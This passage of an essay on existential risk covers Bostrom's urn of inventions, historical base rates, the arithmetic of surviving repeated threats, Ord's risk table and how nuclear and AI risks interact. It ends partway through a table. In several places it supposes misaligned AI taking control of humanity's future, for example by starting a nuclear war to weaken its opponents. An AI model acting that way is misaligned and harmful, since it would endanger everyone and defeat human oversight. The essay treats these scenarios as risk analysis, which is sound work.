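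A list of threats can also be too short, because people may not recognise a threat until long after it appears. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not realise until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have chosen similar compounds containing bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently. He thought this would have caused a catastrophic loss of ozone everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone knew enough to understand it. It is hard to say whether that would have ended civilisation, but nobody listing threats in 1960 would have included refrigerator gases. Nuclear winter is a milder example, since nuclear arsenals had existed for decades before scientists noticed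 what may be their most dangerous effect. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from unforeseen human causes at about one in 30, the same as his figure for engineered pandemics.

Finally, the count depends on where one threat stops and the next begins. In his interview with Filan, Christiano asked whether nuclear war should count as a risk of the industrial revolution, and thought it reasonable to count it that way. By that rule, nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI are all parts of one threat that began in the eighteenth century. He expects the same question to come up about AI. If AI systems do most of the world's research and much of its fighting, people may see any later disaster, including a nuclear war, as something AI caused, even though from the systems' point of view it might come many generations of change after the original transition. Two people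 could therefore look at the same future and disagree about whether it contained one AI threat or ten.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

A few past cases cannot show that more threats will come, so that expectation needs another argument. The best-known one is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls, mostly white, and cannot put any back, because nobody can uninvent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care.

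Bostrom gives an example by changing a fact about physics. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that a bomb could have been made by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, without plutonium or enriched uranium. He calls this case "easy nukes".

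In this version of history, Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing without saying why, few will listen, and if he explains, he spreads the idea. The government could ban nuclear physics, but graduate students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the discovery for themselves. Before long anyone with a grudge could destroy a city. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities, and the authorities confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers and execute offenders on the spot. In his pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can make a bomb. Even then, survivors would remember how to make one, and their descendants could do so again once they had glass and electricity.

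The story is useful because nobody in 1933 knew how hard it would be to make a bomb. That depended on the properties of atomic nuclei, which people could not change.

Bostrom's formal hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require every country to cooperate, and at least a few people are willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. He argues only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

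The hypothesis gives less support to the five-step argument than it first seems to. Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball, so by his standard humanity has drawn no black balls, and the two or three threats counted are dark grey balls. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's output that lasts over a decade. That is far short of extinction, though he mentions a stricter version that requires an existential catastrophe. The hypothesis also needs only one black ball in the urn, which people might draw next year or in five thousand years.

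Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the earlier estimate for nuclear war, shows what the draws so far can add. If people have made $n$ inventions without drawing a black ball, the chance of getting through another $m$ without one is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m$ equals $n$, this is close to a half for any large $n$, so the rule gives about a 50% chance that humanity will draw a black ball by the time it has doubled its stock of inventions. The Jeffreys prior gives about 29%. Both figures are based on the assumptions that every draw is equally risky and that we start with no idea how many black balls there are, so they mostly reflect ignorance.

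Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason to doubt that the draws are alike. He thinks our survival so far is reasonable evidence that there is no trivially easy way to destroy the world by accident, but weak evidence about what people could find by looking for it. Even a few molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random mixing have tried almost none of them, while a person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the promising ones. Dangerous weapons usually come from that sort of search.

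Nielsen also checks whether easy nukes are plausible. The energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Modern warheads are even cheaper, at about $8,000 per kiloton for one large American bomb. So bombs are rare because the material is hard to get, not because the energy is expensive.

His other example is a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and release more oxygen, so somebody with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole desert alight. The planet would seem safe until its scientists understood enough chemistry, and after that anyone could burn it. Whether such a recipe exists depends on the materials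 present as well as on the laws of physics.

These cases show that a very dangerous discovery could be waiting without anyone suspecting it, but not that one is. Nielsen describes the opposite view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, that people are extremely unlikely ever to find a capability that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without stronger government. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life and has begun to doubt it. The evidence so far fits both hypotheses.

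### Other base rates

A forecaster who distrusts a list of two or three threats can look for a larger reference class, meaning a set of past cases that supplies a base rate. Several are available, but estimates based on them differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mainly because they include different kinds of cases.

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt searched Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. He found eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven of these 17 events happened after 1500, which gives a rate of about 2% a year, or two per century.

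The match with the five-step argument is a coincidence, because Steinhardt counted disasters that happened rather than technologies that might cause one. His threshold today would be about 80 million deaths, which is not the end of civilisation. With 11 cases, the 95% interval is much narrower, at roughly 1.1 to 3.8 per century, but Steinhardt suspects that much of the apparent rise in disasters after 1500, and again between 1850 and 1950, comes from better record-keeping. He also notes an unusual calm since about 1960, which he attributes to better food supplies and to a peace between the great powers that may now be breaking down.

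His data also show that a disaster that kills 10% of humanity happens about once every 500 years, a tenth as often as one that kills 1%. If the same pattern held for even worse disasters, one that killed everyone would happen about once every 5,000 years. Humans have existed for 40 times as long as that, so the pattern must break down at some level of severity, and we cannot extrapolate the rate of extinction from the rate of ordinary disasters.

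The 2,000 centuries of human survival are a reference class too. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural diseases and changes of climate did not wipe out humanity in that time. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this record to limit how high the yearly chance of natural extinction could be. If it were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the true figure is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000 a year, or about 0.1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would still be only 10%.

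Only survivors can look at such a record, as with nuclear war, but the three researchers concluded that this was unlikely to change the result much, partly because other evidence, such as how long mammal species typically last, is consistent with it. Human survival is therefore good evidence that nature poses little danger over a single century, but not evidence about hydrogen bombs, which have existed for less than one of the 2,000 centuries.

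For AI, the answer depends on what kind of thing one thinks it is. Steinhardt observes that people have developed a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition, so newness alone is a poor reason to expect disaster from another one. But he argues that forecasters should ask whether a new technology resembles the things that have caused catastrophes, and he finds that AI does. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, like a new germ, and it may be able to coordinate and seek power, like an army.

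A much gloomier comparison is with what happened to other species when humans arrived. According to Steinhardt's summary, around 34% of mammal species died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, including nearly all the largest ones, compared with the 4% or so expected at the normal rate of extinction. He follows researchers who attribute this mainly to humans and partly to a changing climate. The animals that suffered most had not evolved alongside people and had no defences against them. Bostrom gives two similar cases: the better technology of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals, and European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the peoples of the Americas and Australia.

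These precedents are alarming if advanced AI is like the arrival of a more capable species. But people design AI systems, test them and decide which ones to release, and mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. The choice of reference class largely determines the answer before any numbers are considered. Comparing AI with electricity assumes that it will stay a tool, while comparing it with *Homo sapiens* assumes that it will compete with people for control of the world.

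### Does the rate stay the same?

All these calculations assume that threats will keep appearing at the same rate as in the past. For threats that people make, a constant rate is doubtful even over the last 250 years, since every case on the usual list falls within the last 81. If such threats had been equally likely to appear at any time since industrialisation began, the chance of them all falling within the last 81 years would be about 10% for two threats and about 3% for three. This is some evidence that the rate has risen, but it comes from the same disputed list.

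Bostrom's urn suggests a way to think about the change. The number of threats in a century is the number of important inventions multiplied by the share of them that are dangerous. If people make a thousand such inventions in a century and 0.2% of them could end civilisation, there will be two threats on average. Either the number of inventions or the dangerous share could change.

Invention might slow. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found a similar decline in what each researcher achieved in other fields they examined. If the number of researchers stopped growing, new technologies, including dangerous ones, would probably come more slowly.

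William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably have the opposite effect. The number of human researchers grows by only a few per cent a year, because people take decades to raise and educate. Once AI systems can do the same work, the research workforce can grow many times faster, as developers add chips and make better use of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that ideas get harder to find and that some experiments cannot be hurried, but still think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect this to bring a series of challenges close together, including new weapons of mass destruction and AI takeover.

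Others have described even faster change. Christiano told Filan that the world once took hundreds of years to change a lot and now takes perhaps 20 to 50. He expects this to fall to a couple of years and then a couple of months. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman discussed what it would be like for AI to make thousands of years of intellectual progress in a month. Owen Cotton-Barratt points out in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (2024) that automated research would speed up military technology along with everything else.

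If threats come with technological progress rather than with time, a rate of two per century would become two per decade during such a period. Governments would also have less time to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after Hiroshima. If progress were ten times faster, governments would have two and a half years to do the equivalent, and they could not simply negotiate ten times faster, except perhaps by handing some of the work to AI as well.

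A tenfold speed-up would not necessarily mean ten times as many threats. Some dangerous technologies need mines, factories and years of testing, and more ideas would not remove those delays. Enriching uranium would still take large plants, while a new computer virus would need almost nothing beyond the idea. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that institutions adopt new technology slowly also applies here, although someone who wants to do harm does not have to wait for hospitals and courts. Dangerous inventions could also make up a quite different share of the next century's worth of progress than of the last. Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI's key role may be to open up many new harms one after another. But he expects misaligned AI to become dangerous before it can invent most of them, because an AI needs less skill to bring down a civilisation when a billion copies of it are already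 at work there than when it can only advise one person.

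## How many such threats could humanity survive?

The last step of the five-step argument is a piece of arithmetic. If each threat carries some chance of failure, the odds of coming through all of them shrink as their number grows. Suppose that every threat has the same survival probability, $s$, and that the threats are independent, so that coming through one does not change the odds on the next. Humanity survives the first threat with probability $s$, the first two with probability $s\times s$, and $n$ of them with probability

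$$s^n$$

At $s=0.9$, that is 81% for two threats, 73% for three and 35% for ten. Setting $s^n$ equal to one half and solving for $n$ gives the number of threats at which survival becomes an even bet:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln s}$$

| Survival probability per threat | Threats until the odds fall to 50% | Threats until they fall to 10% | Chance of surviving ten threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 229 | 90% |
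| 0.95 | 13.5 | 45 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 22 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.1% |

With a 99% chance of surviving each threat, humanity could face about ten times as many threats before its chance of surviving them all fell to 50% as it could with a 90% chance. This is because the risk from each threat would be 1% rather than 10%.

The argument is correct that, for any fixed $s$ below 1, the chance of surviving every threat approaches zero, but the decline may be very slow. At $s=0.99$ and one new threat per century, the chance would take about 23,000 years to fall to 10%, roughly twice as long as people have farmed.

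### From a number of threats to a number of years

To turn a number of threats into a length of time, we need the arrival rate. Suppose that new threats appear at random, at an average of $\lambda$ per century. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly $k$ threats in $t$ centuries, and humanity survives $k$ threats with probability $s^k$. Adding up all the possible values of $k$ gives the overall chance of survival:

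$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(\lambda t)^k e^{-\lambda t}}{k!}\,s^k=e^{-\lambda t(1-s)}$$

With 2.5 threats per century and $s=0.9$, the exponent for one century is 2.5 × 0.1, or 0.25, and the chance of survival is $e^{-0.25}$, about 78%. It falls to one half after about 2.8 centuries and to 8% after ten. (Exactly 2.5 threats in every century would give 77%. The random version is slightly kinder because some centuries bring no threats at all.)

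Here is the chance of getting through one century for other values of the two inputs.

| New threats per century | $s=0.99$ | $s=0.9$ | $s=0.8$ | $s=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.8% | 97.5% | 95% | 88% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 2.5 | 97.5% | 78% | 61% | 29% |
| 7 | 93% | 50% | 25% | 3% |

Halving the arrival rate has the same effect as halving the chance of failure, because the formula depends only on their product. But people disagree more about the chance of failure. For a list of two threats, chance variation leaves the arrival rate uncertain by a factor of about 30. Aird's 2020 database of published risk estimates lists figures for AI alone from 0.05% to 50%, a factor of 1,000. Some of that spread arises because the estimators meant different things, but most people who argue about AI risk are arguing about $s$.

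The calculation also assumes that humanity faces each threat only once, but the threat from nuclear weapons persists. If other threats also persist, the risk per century grows as they accumulate. Suppose that 2.5 new threats appear per century. If each poses a single 2% risk of catastrophe, the probability of survival falls to one half in about 14 centuries. If each instead lasts forever and poses a 2% risk in every century after it appears, the probability falls to one half in about 5.4 centuries.

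### Ord's one in six

The same multiplication applies to threats that are present together. It gives the total existential risk, which is the chance of at least one existential catastrophe, from any cause, in a stated period. The best-known estimate comes from Ord's *The Precipice* and covers the hundred years to 2120. Aird reproduces the figures.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
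|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

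These add up to 19%, but adding overstates the total, as it does with yearly odds. Multiplying the chances of surviving each cause gives a slightly lower figure:

$$1-\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{29}{30}\times\frac{29}{30}\times\frac{49}{50}\times\cdots\approx 0.18$$

Ord gives the total as one in six, or about 17%. The small difference from 18% is unsurprising, because he rounded the entries heavily and one in six is the closest simple fraction. The choice between adding the risks and multiplying the chances of survival would matter more if the risks were larger. For example, two independent risks of 50% add up to 100% but leave a 25% chance of survival. Neither method accounts for the ways one threat can cause or prevent another.

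Nuclear war contributes very little to Ord's total. In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord breaks his one in 1,000 into a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next century and a 2% chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. The 5% is low compared with the 38% from Sandberg's crisis calculation, but using 38% instead raises the nuclear risk only to about 0.8% and the total from 17.8% to 18.4%. To change the total much by arguing about nuclear weapons, a critic would have to dispute the 2%, which depends on nuclear winter and on whether survivors could rebuild.

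He divides the AI estimate in a similar way. He thinks people have about an even chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century and that, if they do, humanity has a 20% chance of losing control of its future. Removing the AI estimate would halve the total, to about 9%.

According to Aird, James Fodor, who wrote a critical review of the book, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% and the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%. Fodor warned readers not to take these numbers very seriously. If we put them into the table and change nothing else, the total is still about 5.6%, nearly all of it from the entries for "unforeseen" and "other" human-made risks. Those two are the hardest to examine, because nobody can list the evidence for an unforeseen danger, and "other" covers a mixture of nanotechnology, dystopias, alien life, microbes from other planets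 and radical scientific experiments.

### What the estimate includes

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate for "business as usual" is about one in three. He halves it to one in six because he expects near misses and clearer signs of danger to make people act. He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably take out. At a constant risk of one in six per century, the chance of survival would fall to a half after 3.8 centuries, and at one in three it would do so after 1.7. This is why he thinks a period as dangerous as the present one can last only a handful of centuries before humanity either fails or makes itself safer.

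In his estimate, Ord also dates a catastrophe from the moment it becomes unavoidable, which may be long before anyone dies. If climate change passed a point of no return in 2110 and civilisation collapsed for good in 2300, he would count that as a catastrophe within the hundred years.

The scope of the AI entry is less clear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord mostly discusses a system seizing control of the future, but also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled world and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. He may have included these in his one in 10 estimate, thought them too unlikely to matter, or not estimated them. If he included them, the risk of AI takeover alone would be below one in 10, and if he didn't estimate them, the total risk from AI would be above it.

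Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The total would be about 6% if every figure were three times lower, and about 47% if every figure were three times higher. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even this range surprisingly narrow for such a speculative subject. A commenter there suggests that the factor of three reflects rounding, since rounding to the nearest power of ten changes a number by a factor of at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If so, the factor describes only how precisely Ord reported his opinion, which could itself be wrong by much more.

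When someone makes uncertain guesses about many threats, the highest guess is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. This doesn't show that one in 10 is too high for AI, but it is a reason to want independent evidence for the highest estimate in any such table, especially Ord's, where a few of the largest estimates make up most of the total.

Other people's totals vary widely. Aird lists a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, whose median answer was a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. MacAskill put existential risk in the twenty-first century at about 1%. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. Spread evenly, 30% over five centuries is just under 7% per century, and at that rate the chance of survival would fall to one half after almost ten centuries. At MacAskill's rate, that would take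 about 55 centuries. Aird warns that these estimates are probably not very independent, because many of the people who made them had read one another's work or spoken to one another.

About four years after his book came out, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because emissions were heading for a path between the two lowest of four standard scenarios, and partly because climate scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a collapse in funding for arms control work, and with New START about to expire. He saw large changes in both directions on pandemics and AI. For example, several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two, but Britain and the United States then spent disappointingly little on defences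 against the next pandemic.

Ord did not give new probabilities. He had rounded most of the old ones to about the nearest factor of ten, and he did not think any of the risks had changed that much. Even if nuclear risk had doubled, to one in 500, the total risk would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A single total also treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. *Total existential risk*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia for the effective altruism movement, defends this as a reasonable approximation, because extinction and permanent collapse are both so much worse than a future in which humanity achieves its potential. It gives two exceptions. A future full of suffering could be far worse than extinction. A technology such as AI might also raise the risk of catastrophe while bringing a very good future closer, so a country that banned AI completely might lower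 its total risk and still be making a mistake.

### Ten threats with unknown odds

So far, $s$ has been an assumed value. If we treat it as unknown, the odds of surviving many threats depend on what kind of uncertainty we have about it.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, imagine a universe with a very large number of civilisations, which face $N$ independent threats before they can spread to other planets. Some fraction $f_1$ of civilisations survives the first threat, $f_2$ survives the second, and so on. Nobody knows these fractions, so Gerig and colleagues give each one a separate uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The average value of each fraction is then one half. Because the fractions are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

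$$P(\text{survive all } N)=\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^N$$

For ten threats, this gives one chance in 1,024.

The result changes dramatically if one unknown number applies to every threat. Suppose that a civilisation has the same chance $s$ of surviving each threat, perhaps because the outcome depends mainly on how well its members cooperate, and that every value of $s$ is equally plausible. We then have to average $s^N$ over all the possible values of $s$:

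$$P(\text{survive all } N)=\int_0^1 s^N\,ds=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

For ten threats, this gives one chance in 11.

| Number of threats | Separate unknown odds for each | One shared unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |

A simpler example shows why the two versions differ even though both start with a 50% chance of surviving the first threat. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, surviving each threat with probability 0.99, or careless, surviving each with probability 0.5. Its chance of surviving one threat is the average, 74.5%. If its competence never changes, its chance of surviving ten threats is the average of 90% and 0.1%, or about 45%. If a new coin toss before each threat decides whether humanity is competent or careless, the chance is 0.745 to the power of ten, or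 about 5%. The second figure is lower because ten tosses will almost certainly make humanity careless several times, while a single toss gives it an even chance of never being careless.

If the true value of $s$ is 0.5, humanity has one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten threats, whatever anybody believes. A person should believe the higher figure if they think $s$ might be high and would stay high from one threat to the next.

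Uncertainty about the arrival rate helps in the same way. Suppose that $s=0.9$ and that the rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 4.5 threats per century, which is 2.5 on average. The chance of surviving ten centuries is about 31%, compared with 8% if the rate is known to be 2.5. Gerig and colleagues also consider cases in which nobody knows the number of threats. In one of them the average number is three, a civilisation has an even chance of surviving each, and larger numbers become steadily less likely. The chance of surviving exactly three such threats is 12.5%, but in their example it is 40%, mostly because there is a one in four chance of facing no threats at all. (The paper gives this as 0.8, but its own formula yields 0.4.)

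### What surviving one threat teaches

If the odds are separate for each threat, survival teaches nothing. Humanity could come through nine threats and would still have a 50% chance on the tenth. With one shared unknown, each success is evidence that $s$ is high. Laplace's rule of succession, this time counting survivals, puts the chance of surviving the next threat at 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two and 10/11 after nine. Multiplying them gives the same answer as before:

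$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\cdots\times\frac{10}{11}=\frac{1}{11}$$

The truth is probably somewhere between the two models. Some of what got humanity through the Cold War, such as leaders willing to compromise and officers willing to doubt their instruments, might help with other threats too. Other factors were specific to nuclear weapons, such as the rare material that bombs need, and give no reason to think that a dangerous virus will be hard to make or that AI systems will be easy to align. Surviving the bomb should therefore make people somewhat more hopeful about AI, but by less than the rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

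The nuclear threat is not over, so humanity has not yet fully survived even one such threat. Its survival so far may be weaker evidence still because of the observation selection effect, since nobody would be alive to observe a history in which humanity had died out.

Someone who can't decide between the models can average them. Giving each equal weight puts the chance of surviving ten threats at about 4.6%, roughly half the optimistic model's one in 11, because the pessimistic model adds almost nothing. Over a long enough run of threats, the average depends almost entirely on the most hopeful possibility that a person takes seriously.

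This affects a dispute about whether reducing existential risk is worth the money. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of the risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In the simplest version of the calculation, if the risk is one in six in every century, humanity completes five more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk, and leaving later centuries as they are, raises that to six. If the risk is 1% in every century, doing the same raises the average from 99 to 100. The benefit is one extra century in both cases, so someone who thinks the risk is higher has no stronger reason to reduce it.

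*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that this depends on being nearly certain that the risk stays high. Anyone who gives even a modest probability to a future in which risk falls almost to zero has to include that future in the average, and it may last long enough to outweigh all the others. If there is a 10% chance that $s$ is exactly 1, the probability of survival never falls below 10%, however many threats arrive. I think the mathematics is right, but it doesn't settle how probable such a future is. A tiny probability of an enormous benefit is a weak basis for a decision if nobody can explain why the probability isn't even smaller.

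### Evidence from being early

Besides deriving $2^{-N}$, Gerig and colleagues argue that long-lived civilisations are probably rare, and that ours will probably not become one, because we live early in its possible history. If many civilisations grew to fill their galaxies, nearly everyone who ever lived would live in one of those, and few people would live in a young civilisation on a single planet, as we do.

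The size of this effect depends on $R$, the number of people in a long-lived civilisation divided by the number in a short-lived one. For a single threat with a uniform prior, the chance of long-term survival falls from one half to roughly $1/\ln R$, which is about 7% when $R$ is a million. For two threats and an $R$ of a billion, it falls from 25% to about 0.5%. The effect is still much milder than that of the traditional doomsday argument, which covers only our own civilisation and would cut an even chance of survival to about one in a million when $R$ is a million.

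The conclusion is very sensitive to the assumptions. In the example with an average of three threats and a 40% chance of survival, taking account of our early position lowers that chance to about four in a million if $R$ is a billion. The argument also assumes that we are, in effect, randomly chosen from everyone who actually exists. A rival assumption, that we are randomly chosen from everyone who might have existed, cancels the effect completely, and Gerig and colleagues acknowledge that they disagree among themselves about it. The argument should not change anyone's estimate much when its own proponents disagree about such a basic premise.

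### Can a one-off event have a probability?

Many people distrust all of these figures because they do not rest on a record of past cases. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long series of similar trials. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who defended this view in the 1920s, held that we can speak of the death rate in a large group of people but not of the probability that one particular person will die next year. Humanity will go through the twenty-first century only once, so there is no series of trials in which to count disasters. The fractions of civilisations in Gerig and colleagues' model would be frequencies in this sense, but they cannot be measured because nobody has observed another civilisation.

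The usual reply is that a probability can measure how strongly a person believes something. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this account in the 1920s and 1930s, connecting degrees of belief with the odds at which a person would bet. These beliefs still have to be consistent. Someone who gives a 10% chance to an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and only a 5% chance to one from any cause, would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, but the two beliefs would still be inconsistent. The rules for multiplying and adding probabilities therefore apply to degrees of belief as well as to coin tosses.

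Consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong. One person could put total existential risk at one in six and another at one in a million, and both could be consistent. We normally judge forecasters by their calibration, checking whether the things they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time. A commenter on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* observes that Ord's table contains too few events for this, and that most are too unlikely or too far away. The commenter suggests testing forecasters on other questions and hoping that their skill carries over. Early results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are discouraging, since accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

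Some people who estimate these risks admit that their numbers are rough. Aird records that Christiano estimated in 2019 that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, then added, "If you asked me a second time you’ll get all different numbers."

One compromise is to use such estimates only to rank the threats, ignoring the exact figures. Ord's table would then show that he considers AI more dangerous than nuclear war, and nuclear war more dangerous than asteroids. A ranking may be enough for deciding which danger to study first, but not for estimating how many threats humanity could survive, which requires multiplying probabilities of survival.

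Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book about these risks without giving numbers. A reader who learns only that a risk is "serious" can't tell whether Ord means one in a million, which is enough to justify wearing a seat belt, or something far higher. He does not claim that readers must accept his figures given the evidence in his book.

This is a good defence of stating one's beliefs, though it gives other people little reason to share them. The formulas are most useful for checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone who expects 2.5 new threats per century and gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving each, independently, has to accept a 22% chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years. If that seems absurdly high, they need to change the arrival rate, the survival probability or the assumption of independence.

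## How does each threat change the odds of the other?

Independence is the weakest of those assumptions for nuclear weapons and AI. The same governments compete over both, and each technology can make the other more or less dangerous. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises researchers for treating existential risks as nearly separate problems. Adding up separate estimates can overstate or understate the total risk.

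### What two 10% risks add up to

Suppose that nuclear war and AI takeover each have a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. These are round numbers for the sake of the sum, and 10% is far above most estimates for nuclear war. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the sum of the two chances minus the chance of both:

$$P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A\text{ and }B)$$

If the risks are independent, the chance of both is 1% and the total chance of at least one is 19%. If they overlap completely, so that every future with one catastrophe also has the other, the total is only 10%. If they never occur together, it is 20%. The same two estimates are therefore compatible with any total from 10% to 20%.

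A misaligned AI system might start a nuclear war to weaken the people opposing it. A nuclear specialist and an AI specialist could both include that scenario in their risk estimates, so adding the estimates together would count it twice. If each estimate is 10%, the shared scenario accounts for 4 percentage points of each, and the risks don't otherwise overlap, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 16%.

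One catastrophe can also pre-empt another, since AI cannot take control of humanity's future if humanity is already extinct. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe comes first in 10% of futures, and AI then causes a catastrophe in 10% of the remaining 90%. The AI catastrophe happens in 9% of all futures, so the total is again 19%. But if a forecaster has already allowed for pre-emption and still gives AI 10%, that means 10% of all futures, and the total is 20%. Before combining two estimates, we need to know whether the forecaster meant a share of all futures or only of those in which the other catastrophe hasn't already happened.

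Great-power rivalry could be a common cause of both dangers. Suppose the century is equally likely to be tense or calm, and that each threat has an 18% chance of ending in catastrophe in a tense century and a 2% chance in a calm one. Each risk is still 10% overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18.4%. That is slightly less than the 19% it would be if the threats were independent, because both catastrophes are concentrated in tense centuries. The common cause matters much more for deciding what to do, since eliminating one threat would lower the total risk to 10%, while guaranteeing a calm century would lower it to 4%.

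These totals assume that each 10% already includes the effects of the other threat. If the nuclear specialist ignored what AI might do to nuclear forces, and the AI specialist ignored what a war might do to AI development, both estimates could be too low and the true total could exceed 20%.

Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000, so overlap with the risk from AI could change his total by at most a tenth of a percentage point. On his figures, the interaction matters only if nuclear weapons change the risk from AI, or AI greatly changes the risk from nuclear weapons.

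### Dangers that last and dangers that pass

The two threats also depend on time in different ways. Nuclear war is mainly a state risk, meaning that exposure to it grows for as long as a situation lasts. Every year with large arsenals brings another chance of war. AI takeover is mainly a transition risk, meaning that it comes from passing through a change once, however long the change takes. Most of the danger comes when people first build systems capable of takeover. Waiting ten years before building them adds no takeover risk, and could reduce it if people use the time well.

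Neither threat fits its category perfectly. A new weapon can create a short period of unusual nuclear danger before rivals adapt. AI could become a state risk if computers became so cheap and powerful that anyone could build a superintelligent system at home, because the danger would then last as long as people had such computers.

### What would a year's delay do?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) used this distinction to ask whether humanity should want superintelligent AI sooner or later. A delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. But it also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, which McAleese assumes an aligned superintelligence could remove.

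He guessed that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He took his figures for the other risks from Ord. The table shows what these figures imply for a one-year delay, assuming the risk from other new technologies is spread evenly over a century.

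| Source of risk | Change in existential risk from a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI, after another year of alignment research | Down by 1 percentage point |
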